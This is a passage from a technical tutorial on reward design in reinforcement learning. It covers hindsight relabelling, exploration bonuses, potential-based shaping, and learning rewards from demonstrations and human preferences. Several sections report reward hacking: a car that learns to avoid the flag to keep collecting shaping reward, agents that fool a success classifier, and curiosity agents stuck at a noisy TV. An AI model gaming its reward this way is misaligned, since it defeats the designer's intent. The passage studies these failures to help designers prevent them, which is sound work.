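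A language model can also rewrite the run itself. In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way. It wrote a short plan for fetching the star and kept it in its notes for later tasks. The researchers tested 40 such plans, and the agent reached the goal with 34 of them. In this grid world, the method raised average reward by 80% over a basic agent. In a simulated office, however, an agent that wrote general reflections on its mistakes answered questions slightly more accurately than one using this method.

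Relabelling is sound only if the run achieved the new goal. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, changes the target of a failed calculation to the number the model produced. This makes sense if the task is to combine given numbers to reach a target and the model's arithmetic is correct. But if the model has wrongly written that 17 × 24 is 398, changing the target to 398 rewards the mistake.

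Relabelling also helps less when the agent keeps failing in the same way, because, as Xu and colleagues note, repetitive failures contain few useful new goals. In the pushing task, if the arm never touches the box, the achieved goal is always the box's starting position. Every relabelled run then counts as a success from the first step, and the agent learns nothing about how to move the box.

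## Rewarding exploration

An exploration bonus can help where relabelling can't. Because it rewards the agent for reaching something new, a robot arm's first touch of the box earns something even when the box ends up nowhere near its target. At each step the agent receives

r = r_task + β · b,

where b is the bonus and β is its weight. The designer doesn't want novelty for its own sake, so this is another case where the agent's reward differs from the designer's measure. The training software computes the bonus from what the agent has already seen, and the same state therefore earns less on later visits.

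Researchers call such rewards intrinsic, a term they borrowed from psychology. Singh and colleagues trace it to a 1950 paper by Harlow, who found that rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without outside reward. Other experiments showed that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and would cross electrified grids to explore one.

### The game most methods are tested on

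The usual test for exploration methods is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player may go hundreds of steps between rewards. The simplest exploration method, ε-greedy, takes a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated return. It does badly in this game. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a purely random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Good learning algorithms can use those rare successes to reach about 2,500 points without an exploration bonus, compared with 4,753 for the average human.

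### Counting visits

The oldest kind of bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has visited a state:

b = 1/√N.

The square root comes from statistics. When someone estimates an average from N samples, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so this bonus is largest where the agent's knowledge is least certain. A bonus of 1/N looks similar but falls much faster. With a weight of 0.05, the two compare as follows:

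| Visits to the state | 0.05/√N | 0.05/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng about bonuses that shrink as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of visits to a state. Such bonuses can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour in a reasonable number of steps, because the agent may give up on a state after a few unlucky visits.

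Counting works in a small grid, but in a video game almost every image is new in some detail, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they derived from a density model. This is a program that assigns a probability to each image based on the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. If the model behaved like a simple tally, with N̂ sightings of this image out of n̂ in total, then

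ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Solving these two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose a model gives an image a probability of 0.001. If one more sighting raises this to 0.002, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the image is nearly new. If it rises only to 0.0011, the pseudo-count is about 10. A model is useful because it can also give a pseudo-count above zero to an image that the agent has never seen, if the image resembles familiar ones.

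Bellemare and colleagues checked this in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count was almost zero when the chicken first reached the other side, and it grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but a bonus mainly needs to rank states by familiarity.

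In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with this bonus learned to travel through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, while most published agents at the time scored close to zero. One run consistently scored 6,600 points after 100 million frames.

The designer also has to decide whether the count restarts with each run. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compares a bonus for what is new in the agent's lifetime with one for what is new in the current run. The lifetime bonus did well in Montezuma's Revenge, where the rooms are always the same. The per-run bonus did better in Habitat, a simulator that puts the agent in a different building each time, because a corridor may look like hundreds of earlier ones and still lead somewhere the agent hasn't been in this run. Multiplying the two bonuses nearly matched the better one in Montezuma's Revenge, and in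 Habitat it beat the lifetime bonus but not the per-run one. The product is a sensible default for a designer who doesn't know which bonus suits the task.

### Rewarding surprise

A second family of bonuses uses a model that predicts what will happen next. Predictions tend to be poor in unfamiliar situations, so the size of the error can measure novelty. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) explains why predicting the next image pixel by pixel, the obvious approach, fails. An agent watching leaves move in a breeze will never predict the position of each leaf, so it will always earn a bonus for watching them, even though they have nothing to do with its possible actions.

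Their solution is to predict only the parts of the image that matter to the agent. It takes three steps:

1. A network turns each image s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. A second network sees the features of two consecutive images and has to guess which action the agent took in between. Training on this task teaches the first network to keep details that reveal the agent's actions, and gives it no reason to keep the leaves.
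3. A third network predicts the features of the next image from the current features and the action. Its error is the bonus:

b = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and φ(s′) is what the agent then sees.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a version of the game Doom with nine connected rooms, where the only reward was 1 for finding a vest. The shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. Agents with the curiosity bonus learned the task from far less experience than agents without it. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone got through a large part of the first level.

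### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues simplified the prediction problem until it had nothing to do with the game's dynamics. Random network distillation uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers f(s). The second, f̂, trains on the agent's own images to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is its error:

b = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

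The numbers f(s) have no meaning, but the second network can copy them only for images like those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this by training the second network on handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it.

Random network distillation removes two causes of prediction error that don't indicate novelty. A model of the game can fail because the game is random or because the model is too simple to capture the rules. The fixed network's output depends only on the current image, and the second network can be made large enough to copy it. In Montezuma's Revenge, after nearly two billion frames, agents with random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents with no bonus and 400 for agents that instead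 predicted the features of the next image.

The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level, because the last room is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish, the agent has to walk past two easy doors and save its keys. Opening a door brings points immediately, and the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points. Burda and colleagues conclude that the method works well for short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but can't coordinate choices over a long period.

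*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed output with random draws from a normal distribution. This allows a mathematical analysis of how the bonus shrinks with experience. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, but similar images tend to produce similar outputs.

### Returning to a promising place first

All these bonuses fade as places become familiar, which can leave areas unexplored. Suppose an agent explores half of the left wing of a building, then spends a long time in the right wing. By the time the right wing is familiar, the entrance to the left wing is familiar too, so no bonus leads the agent back to the unexplored half. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call this detachment in *First return, then explore*. They also describe derailment, where an agent's random exploratory actions throw it off course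 as it tries to return to a distant place.

Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way, for example by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace the stored route to an old place if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

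To identify new places, the software shrinks each image until similar ones look identical and groups those together. This phase produces action sequences that work only if nothing unexpected happens, so a second phase uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that copes with random disturbances.

| Player or method | Score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| Next-image prediction error (Burda and colleagues) | 400 |
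| No bonus (Burda and colleagues) | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Pseudo-counts, best run (Bellemare and colleagues) | 6,600 |
| Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues) | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, images only (Ecoffet and colleagues) | 43,791 |
| Human world record | 1.2 million |
| Go-Explore with position, level and keys (Ecoffet and colleagues) | 1,731,645 |

The scores come from different learning algorithms and amounts of training, so small gaps between them mean little. One Go-Explore score is about 40 times the other because the two versions group places differently. In the higher-scoring version, the designer grouped them by room, position, level and keys held. A designer who can name the features that matter for exploration can therefore gain more by specifying them than by choosing a better bonus.

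Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and was rewarded only for choosing the correct shelf. It found solutions for all four shelves, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials. A control agent with a count bonus used the same grouping of places and 50 times as much experience, but it never found the reward. The control agent received a bonus for touching the object but didn't learn to grasp it reliably, so it couldn't reach most of the remaining places.

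Go-Explore doesn't change the task's reward, so it gives the agent no incentive to neglect the task. But it needs a way to return the agent to states it has already visited. Most simulators can easily restore a saved state. This is impossible on a physical robot, so the agent would have to use a goal-conditioned policy like those in the previous section. Ecoffet and colleagues showed that the policy-based version also works and can handle randomness throughout training.

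### Rewards for control and variety

Some intrinsic rewards encourage an agent to gain abilities rather than visit new places, and they need no task. One of these, empowerment, measures how much control the agent has over what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that follow, or how much an observer could learn about the action from its result. If four moves lead to four different cells, an observer can tell which move was made, and empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a dead end where three of the moves hit a wall, only two results are possible and empowerment falls to 1 bit, so an agent with this reward avoids getting stuck.

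Diversity rewards train one policy to behave in many distinguishable ways. At the start of a run, the software picks a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy. A second network then tries to guess z from the states that the agent visits, and the reward is

b = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where q(z|s) is the probability that the network assigns to the right number and p(z) is the probability of picking it by chance. With ten skills, a sure and correct guess earns ln 10, or about 2.3, and a guess at chance level earns 0. Each skill therefore has to lead to states that the others don't visit.

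A designer can train such skills before there is a task and look for a useful one once there is. But neither reward specifies which differences are useful. A robot whose ten skills were standing still in ten different spots would earn the full diversity reward. The designer can reduce this problem by giving the second network only the features that matter, such as the position of an object the robot should learn to move.

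### Agents with nothing but curiosity

If a bonus alone leads to good behaviour, many tasks may need no reward design. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by training agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

The curious agents scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games when their features were learned by predicting actions, and in 70% when the features came from a random network. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When two curious agents played each other in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game software crashed.

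Beating a random player is a weak test, and games suit curious agents unusually well. In Breakout, the player hits a ball into a wall of bricks. Every hit scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. When the player runs out of lives, the game restores the original wall, which the agent has seen thousands of times. An agent that seeks surprises therefore learns to stay alive. The same holds in most games where death sends the player back to the start. Game designers also tend to put new scenery and challenges where successful players will find them, so novelty and score rise together.

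Burda and colleagues removed a more direct hint, the signal that a run has ended. Training software normally sends this signal to the learning algorithm, which then treats the agent's future reward as zero. In Breakout, a constant reward of 1 per step with that signal would be enough for a high score, because surviving longer also means hitting more bricks. Without the signal, death was an ordinary step that led back to the opening scene.

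Few real tasks have these properties. If a household robot drops a glass, no reset returns it to a familiar kitchen, and the broken pieces form a pattern it has never seen. Even in games, curiosity failed where novelty had little to do with score. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with random network distillation repeatedly put themselves in danger once they had collected the points they could reach reliably. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to survive and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

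### The noisy television

The best-known failure of curiosity bonuses began as a thought experiment in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors finds a television showing random noise. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it keeps receiving the bonus and stays in front of the screen.

Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last room. Agents without a curiosity bonus never reached that room, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned the task after much longer training.

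Pathak and colleagues designed their features to ignore leaves, but those features don't solve this version of the problem. They filter out things that the agent's actions don't affect, and here the agent can affect what it sees by using the remote control.

The problem also appears without a television. The standard Atari tests sometimes repeat the agent's previous action at random, so that agents can't memorise a fixed sequence of moves. The agents that averaged 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge had settled at the boundary between two rooms that look completely different. Because of the random repeats, they could never predict whether one more step would take them across. They went back and forth and were rewarded for a large prediction error each time.

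Several methods make a bonus less sensitive to noise. Schmidhuber's proposal from the early 1990s, which Barto, Singh and Lewis describe in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, rewards improvement in predictions instead of prediction error. Random noise then earns no bonus, because predictions of it don't improve. But measuring improvement at every step is slow with a large network. Random network distillation takes less computation, and randomly repeated actions don't affect it directly because it never predicts what comes next. But a screen that always shows new pictures can still produce images unlike any in its training data. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces a new way of estimating counts and compares it with random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge. The two scored about the same in the standard game, but the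 count method did better when the researchers made randomly repeated actions more frequent. A count is probably the safer choice where outcomes depend heavily on chance.

Sudden changes can also make a prediction bonus uninformative. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that a bonus lowered the score in Q\*bert. When the game changed dramatically, the predictor couldn't adapt quickly, so almost every state earned about the same bonus, which gave the agent no guidance.

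A language model that trains on problems with a pass-or-fail reward would face both difficulties. Almost every long answer is new, so counting whole answers is useless, and nonsense is always hard to predict. A bonus would have to be based on counts of something coarser, such as the final result or the method used. It would also have to stay well below the reward for a correct answer, or the model could earn more by giving new wrong answers than by giving correct ones.

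### Results outside Montezuma's Revenge

Most researchers tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and reported the score there. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) checked how well the gains carried over to other Atari games in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They combined the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, with each of four bonuses and trained every agent for 200 million frames.

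In Montezuma's Revenge, two older pseudo-count methods and the newer random network distillation all reached about 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy exploration. Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus gained much less. In six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses did not perform visibly differently from ε-greedy exploration, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy did clearly better. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and hurt by about as much in others. The games where they helped weren't mainly the ones classed as hard to explore.

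Taïga and colleagues then tested whether poor tuning or short training explained the result. They retuned the weights of two of the bonuses on five other games, which improved results on those five but not on easy games outside the set. They also trained for a billion frames on the hard games, and the bonuses still gave no advantage.

The result is somewhat unfair to random network distillation. In an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that they used only the bonus and left out other techniques that were critical to the original score. The result also seems to conflict with that of Bellemare and colleagues, who had found benefits across 60 games. Their learning algorithm failed to do much better than random play in 15 games without a bonus and in 10 with one. The results probably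 differ because their algorithm was weaker. Researchers had classed the six games as hard because an early system failed at them with ε-greedy exploration, but Rainbow no longer failed at them. A bonus can therefore make up for a weakness that a better learner doesn't have, just as the best reward in the Hungry-Thirsty grid depended on the agent's limits.

*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) changes ε-greedy slightly so that the agent repeats each random action for a random number of steps. This improved performance on hard games with little or no loss on the others. Intrinsic rewards often did better still on the hard games but significantly hurt performance on the rest. A designer should therefore try the simpler method first and add an intrinsic reward only if the agent still never finds the task's reward.

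### When a bonus changes the best policy

A bonus is harmless in the long run if it eventually stops influencing the agent's choices. A count bonus in a finite world does this by itself, though it can take a while. Suppose success is worth 1, a run lasts 100 steps and β is 0.05. If the agent wanders through states that it has visited N times each, the bonuses add up to

100 × 0.05/√N = 5/√N.

On its first pass, the agent earns a total bonus of 5 for wandering, which is more than the reward for completing the task. The total falls to 1 when the agent has visited each state 25 times, and to 0.05 after 10,000 visits to each. In an environment with endless new states, visit counts stay low and the bonus may never fall below the task's reward.

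Some bonuses don't fade at all. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give an example with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 each time the agent pulls it. They added a common kind of bonus for varied behaviour, equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. The best policy for the task is to find the right lever and keep pulling it, which earns 10 per step and no bonus, because the entropy is zero. An agent that cycles through ten levers, including the right one, averages only 1 per step from the levers but gets a bonus of 10 × ln 10, or about 23. Its total of about 24 is higher than the best policy's 10, even though it does a tenth as well at the task. Their trained agents did go back and forth between the right lever and the others.

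One solution is to reduce β to zero during training, so that the final reward is the task's own. Another is to give the bonus the form of potential-based shaping, which pays for changes in a score and cancels out over a run. The standard theorem covers only potentials that depend on the current state, whereas novelty depends on everything the agent has seen. Lidayan and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole history h as part of the state. A potential Φ(h) can then measure how much the agent has learned, and the bonus is

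b = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h).

They prove that if this potential is bounded and never decreases, the best policy under the combined reward eventually comes as close as desired to the best policy for the task. This is because such a potential must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, no policy can gain much by raising it further, so the bonus no longer favours one policy over another.

For the levers, the potential can be the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9, trying a new lever earns 0.9 more than repeating an old one. Once the agent has tried all 100, the bonus is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 whichever lever it pulls. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it, and they still learned to pull only the right lever.

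Like any constant penalty per step, that leftover −10 matters if the agent can end a run early. The designer can avoid it by subtracting the potential's maximum value from the potential. If the potential is the number of levers tried minus 100, it rises from −100 to 0, and the bonus is zero once the agent has tried every lever.

Lidayan and colleagues also tested the idea in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag. The reward is −1 per step until the car gets there. They compared three kinds of extra reward, with ten agents for each:

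| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| The car's current distance from the bottom of the valley | Agents climbed higher early on, then learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the extra reward |
| Ordinary shaping, with that distance as the potential | The best policy stayed the same, but agents learned no faster |
| Shaping over the history, with the greatest distance so far as the potential | Agents reached the flag sooner and kept doing so |

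The ordinary version probably failed because the car has to roll back down to gain speed, and it loses reward each time it does. The greatest distance reached so far never decreases, so with a reward based on it, the car loses nothing by rolling back. Lidayan and colleagues smoothed this record over time because the car sometimes reaches a new height by luck before it can do so reliably.

Curiosity is harder to convert, because prediction error can fall as well as rise. One proposal is to split it into two parts. The first is an ordinary potential that scores each state by the error of a fixed model, which encourages visits to unfamiliar states. The second is the best accuracy the agent's predictions have reached so far on a fixed set of examples. The designer can replace the model and the examples between runs but not during one. An agent that stays in front of a television can't keep raising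 that accuracy forever, and it gets no reward from the first part because a potential gives reward only when its value changes. The designer still has to do this conversion by hand and find a measure of knowledge that has an upper limit.

### Setting and monitoring the weight

The weight β has no natural value, because bonuses come in different units. Bellemare and colleagues chose 0.05 after trying a coarse range of values. In the curiosity study, Burda and colleagues used 0.01 without tuning and improved the score in four of five games with sparse rewards. Neither value is a useful guide for a different bonus or task reward.

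It helps to put the bonus on a stable scale first, because prediction errors can differ greatly between environments and usually shrink during training. Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns vary, so that one weight could work in many games. But if this estimate follows recent values closely, it shrinks along with the errors, and the normalised bonus stays large. A designer who normalises this way should reduce β deliberately rather than rely on the bonus to fade.

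The designer can then estimate the largest bonus an agent could collect in one run by wandering, as in the calculation above, and compare it with the value of success. The bonus can be larger at the start, when the agent has no other guidance, but by the end of training it should be much smaller than any difference in task reward that matters.

The two rewards may also need different treatment. Random network distillation estimates future task reward and future bonuses separately, so each can have its own discount factor. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the task reward's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the bonus's factor as well made the score worse. Burda and colleagues also let the bonus estimate continue past the end of a game, so that the agent wouldn't be too cautious to try a risky jump into a new room. They didn't do this for the task reward, because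 an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

As with shaping, the designer should plot the two returns separately during training, and add a plain measure of exploration such as the number of rooms found. Certain patterns point to a likely cause:

| Pattern during training | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High bonus, no task reward, no new places | The agent has found a source of noise or a loop | Watch some runs, then change the features or use counts |
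| High bonus, no task reward, many new places | The world is large or the measure of novelty is too fine | Group similar states, or train for longer |
| Bonus close to zero, no task reward | Novelty ran out before the first success | Use finer features, or return to stored states as Go-Explore does |
| Task reward falls while the bonus rises | The bonus outweighs the task | Lower β or fade it out |

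The timing of the fade should depend on these curves. If β reaches zero before the agent has found the task's reward, the agent again has nothing to learn from. It is safer to begin reducing β once the agent succeeds regularly. The designer should also compare the final policy with that of an agent trained with β = 0, preferably on several tasks, since a value of β that works in one game may lower the score in another.

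## Learning the reward from human behaviour and judgements

Relabelling and exploration bonuses still need a program that can recognise success, and for many tasks nobody can write one. People can tell a graceful backflip from a clumsy one, or see whether a cloth lies smoothly over a box, but they struggle to turn these judgements into code. The designer can instead collect evidence from people and fit a reward to it, often in the form of a reward model, a trained function that predicts reward. People who can do the task can demonstrate it, and those who can't may still be able to supply pictures of the finished result or say which of two attempts is better.

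### Working backwards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains their reasoning. A reward can apply more widely than a policy. For example, a driver's policy lists what to do at every junction in one town, but a reward that weighs time against tolls also works in the next town.

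Suppose the environment is finite, the designer knows how it responds to each action, and the reward depends only on the state. Let V(s) be the expert's expected return from state s. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when, in every state, the expert's action a\* leads on average to at least as good a next state as any other action a:

E[ V(s′) | s, a\* ] ≥ E[ V(s′) | s, a ].

Each V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so a linear program can search for rewards that satisfy all these inequalities. But a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, whatever behaviour was observed, because it makes every V zero.

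Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. Their program favours rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, and it penalises large rewards, so most states end up with none. These are sensible rules of thumb, but the method still assumes the expert never makes a mistake.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption. In their model, an expert can take any path ζ, but is more likely to take one with a higher return R(ζ):

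P(ζ) = exp R(ζ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp R over all possible paths. The return is a weighted sum of features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over paths match the average features of the demonstrations. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no preference between paths beyond what the features require.

Suppose a driver has two routes and takes the motorway on 80 trips out of 100. A reward of zero predicts 50 motorway trips, so it no longer fits. The best fit makes the motorway four times as likely as the other route, which requires a difference in return of ln 4, or about 1.39. The 20 other trips show how strong the preference is. If the driver had always taken the motorway, the best-fitting difference would grow without limit, and the designer would have to restrain it with a penalty on large weights.

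With many routes, the algorithm compares the average features of the routes it predicts with those of the routes drivers took. If drivers cover more motorway miles than predicted, it raises the weight on motorway miles. It stops when the averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. An earlier kind of inverse reinforcement learning reached 77.7%, so learning the drivers' preferences by either method gave most of the gain.

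The formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles random outcomes by letting each choice depend only on what the expert knows when making it. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer call it the most popular form of the method at the time.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

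The maximum-entropy method rules out a reward of zero when the expert shows any preference, but it doesn't identify a single reward. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the return of every path between the same two states by the same amount. This leaves the probabilities of those paths unchanged, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the original reward from a shaped version of it.

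In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng argue that the designer may not need the true reward. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, two policies with the same average features earn the same return, whatever the weights are. An agent that matches the expert's average features therefore does as well as the expert, even if the algorithm infers the wrong weights.

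This reply works only if the feature list includes everything that matters and the agent can match the expert. Demonstrations from drivers who never crash show that a crash is bad, but not whether its reward should be minus a thousand or minus a million. The difference doesn't matter for an agent that drives equally well. But an agent with slower brakes can't be both as fast and as safe as those drivers, and the demonstrations don't show how much speed it should give up to reduce the risk of a crash.

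Demonstrations are also laborious to collect, particularly when someone has to guide a robot arm by hand. People cannot demonstrate some behaviours at all, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

### Showing the finished result

If a user can recognise success but would rather not demonstrate the task, pictures of successful outcomes may be enough to learn a reward. The designer trains a classifier, a network that estimates the probability p that an image shows success, and uses log p as the reward. The reward is −4.6 when p is 0.01, −0.7 when p is 0.5, and almost 0 when p is 0.99.

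*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows why training such a classifier only once, before the agent starts, doesn't work well. The agent looks for images that the classifier scores highly, and some of these are unlike anything in the training data. The classifier may mistake them for successes, and the agent then learns to produce them.

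They combined two remedies. At regular intervals, the robot shows the user the recent image with the highest estimated chance of success and asks whether it shows success. Active learning systems usually ask about the cases where the classifier is least certain. Here the damage comes from images wrongly classified as successes, so it makes more sense to check those the classifier rates highest.

The other remedy, called VICE, adds images from the agent's own experience to the training data as failures. If the agent finds a way to fool the classifier, training on the resulting images as failures soon lowers their score. VICE also labels the agent's real successes as failures, but similar images appear as successes in the user's examples, so the classifier's score for them should settle in between, still well above its score for obvious failures.

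A real robot arm learned three tasks from camera images, with 80 pictures of success for each. The table gives the success rate over ten trials:

| Task | Questions to the user | Classifier trained once | With questions | With VICE | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

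Training took between 90 minutes and four hours per task. For the cloth, the researchers also tried a hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position, but the gripper went straight there and the cloth didn't drape. The bookshelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest. The classifier could accept any of them, whereas a single goal image would have tied the robot to one.

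The exact rates are uncertain with ten trials per task, but the classifier that was trained only once failed all thirty of its trials. A designer who uses a classifier as the reward should therefore update it throughout training. The method also suits only tasks where success is visible in the final state. It wouldn't work for a backflip, because a picture of a robot standing upright can't show whether it has just done one.

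### Comparing two clips

For behaviour that unfolds over time, people can compare two short videos. These comparisons train a neural network, and nobody has to list outcomes in advance, whereas Shi and Knox's procedure used comparisons to weight outcomes the designer had already listed.

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the returns that the reward model predicts for two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

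P(1 over 2) = exp R₁ / (exp R₁ + exp R₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two paths to choose from. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings determines the expected result.

Suppose the predicted returns are 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second. Under the model, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13, and the network changes little. If the person picks the second, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two returns towards each other about seven times as hard as it would have pushed them apart had the person picked the first.

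Only the difference between the returns matters, so if both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes nothing. But as the section on hand-written rewards showed, such a constant can determine whether an agent finishes a task or drags it out. The designer has to set the constant some other way, because comparisons between clips of equal length can't identify it.

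### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this work with neural networks and complex tasks. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment and learns from the rewards that the current reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
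3. A person marks which clip is better, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare.
4. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and the agent continues with the updated rewards.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of either answer never exceeds 95%. For a pair whose returns differ by 10, one careless click then produces a loss of 3 instead of 10.

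To deal with the undetermined constant, they shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also stopped runs from ending when the robot fell over, because an early ending would have given the agent a hint about the task that didn't come from the human.

The people making the comparisons were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per pair.

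| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to agents trained on the true reward, but less stable |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning in most games, better than the game score in Enduro, stuck on the first level in Q\*bert |
| One-legged robot does backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| Two-legged robot runs on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
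| Car stays level with others in Enduro | 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of background confused it |

The backflip is the most convincing case because the task had no existing reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the judgements took less than an hour, while the researchers needed two hours to write a reward by hand. The hand-written reward produced a less elegant backflip. The researchers gave the feedback themselves in the last three tasks, so these results don't show how well an outsider would do.

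In the racing game Enduro, the learning algorithm rarely overtakes another car by luck, so the game score gives it little guidance. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, so they were shaping the reward without knowing it. The agent trained on their preferences beat the one trained on the score.

The comparisons had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, agents in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model was trained only on early play, so it captured only part of the game. Classifiers trained only once failed for the same reason, and stronger optimisation makes the problem worse.

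### From video clips to language models

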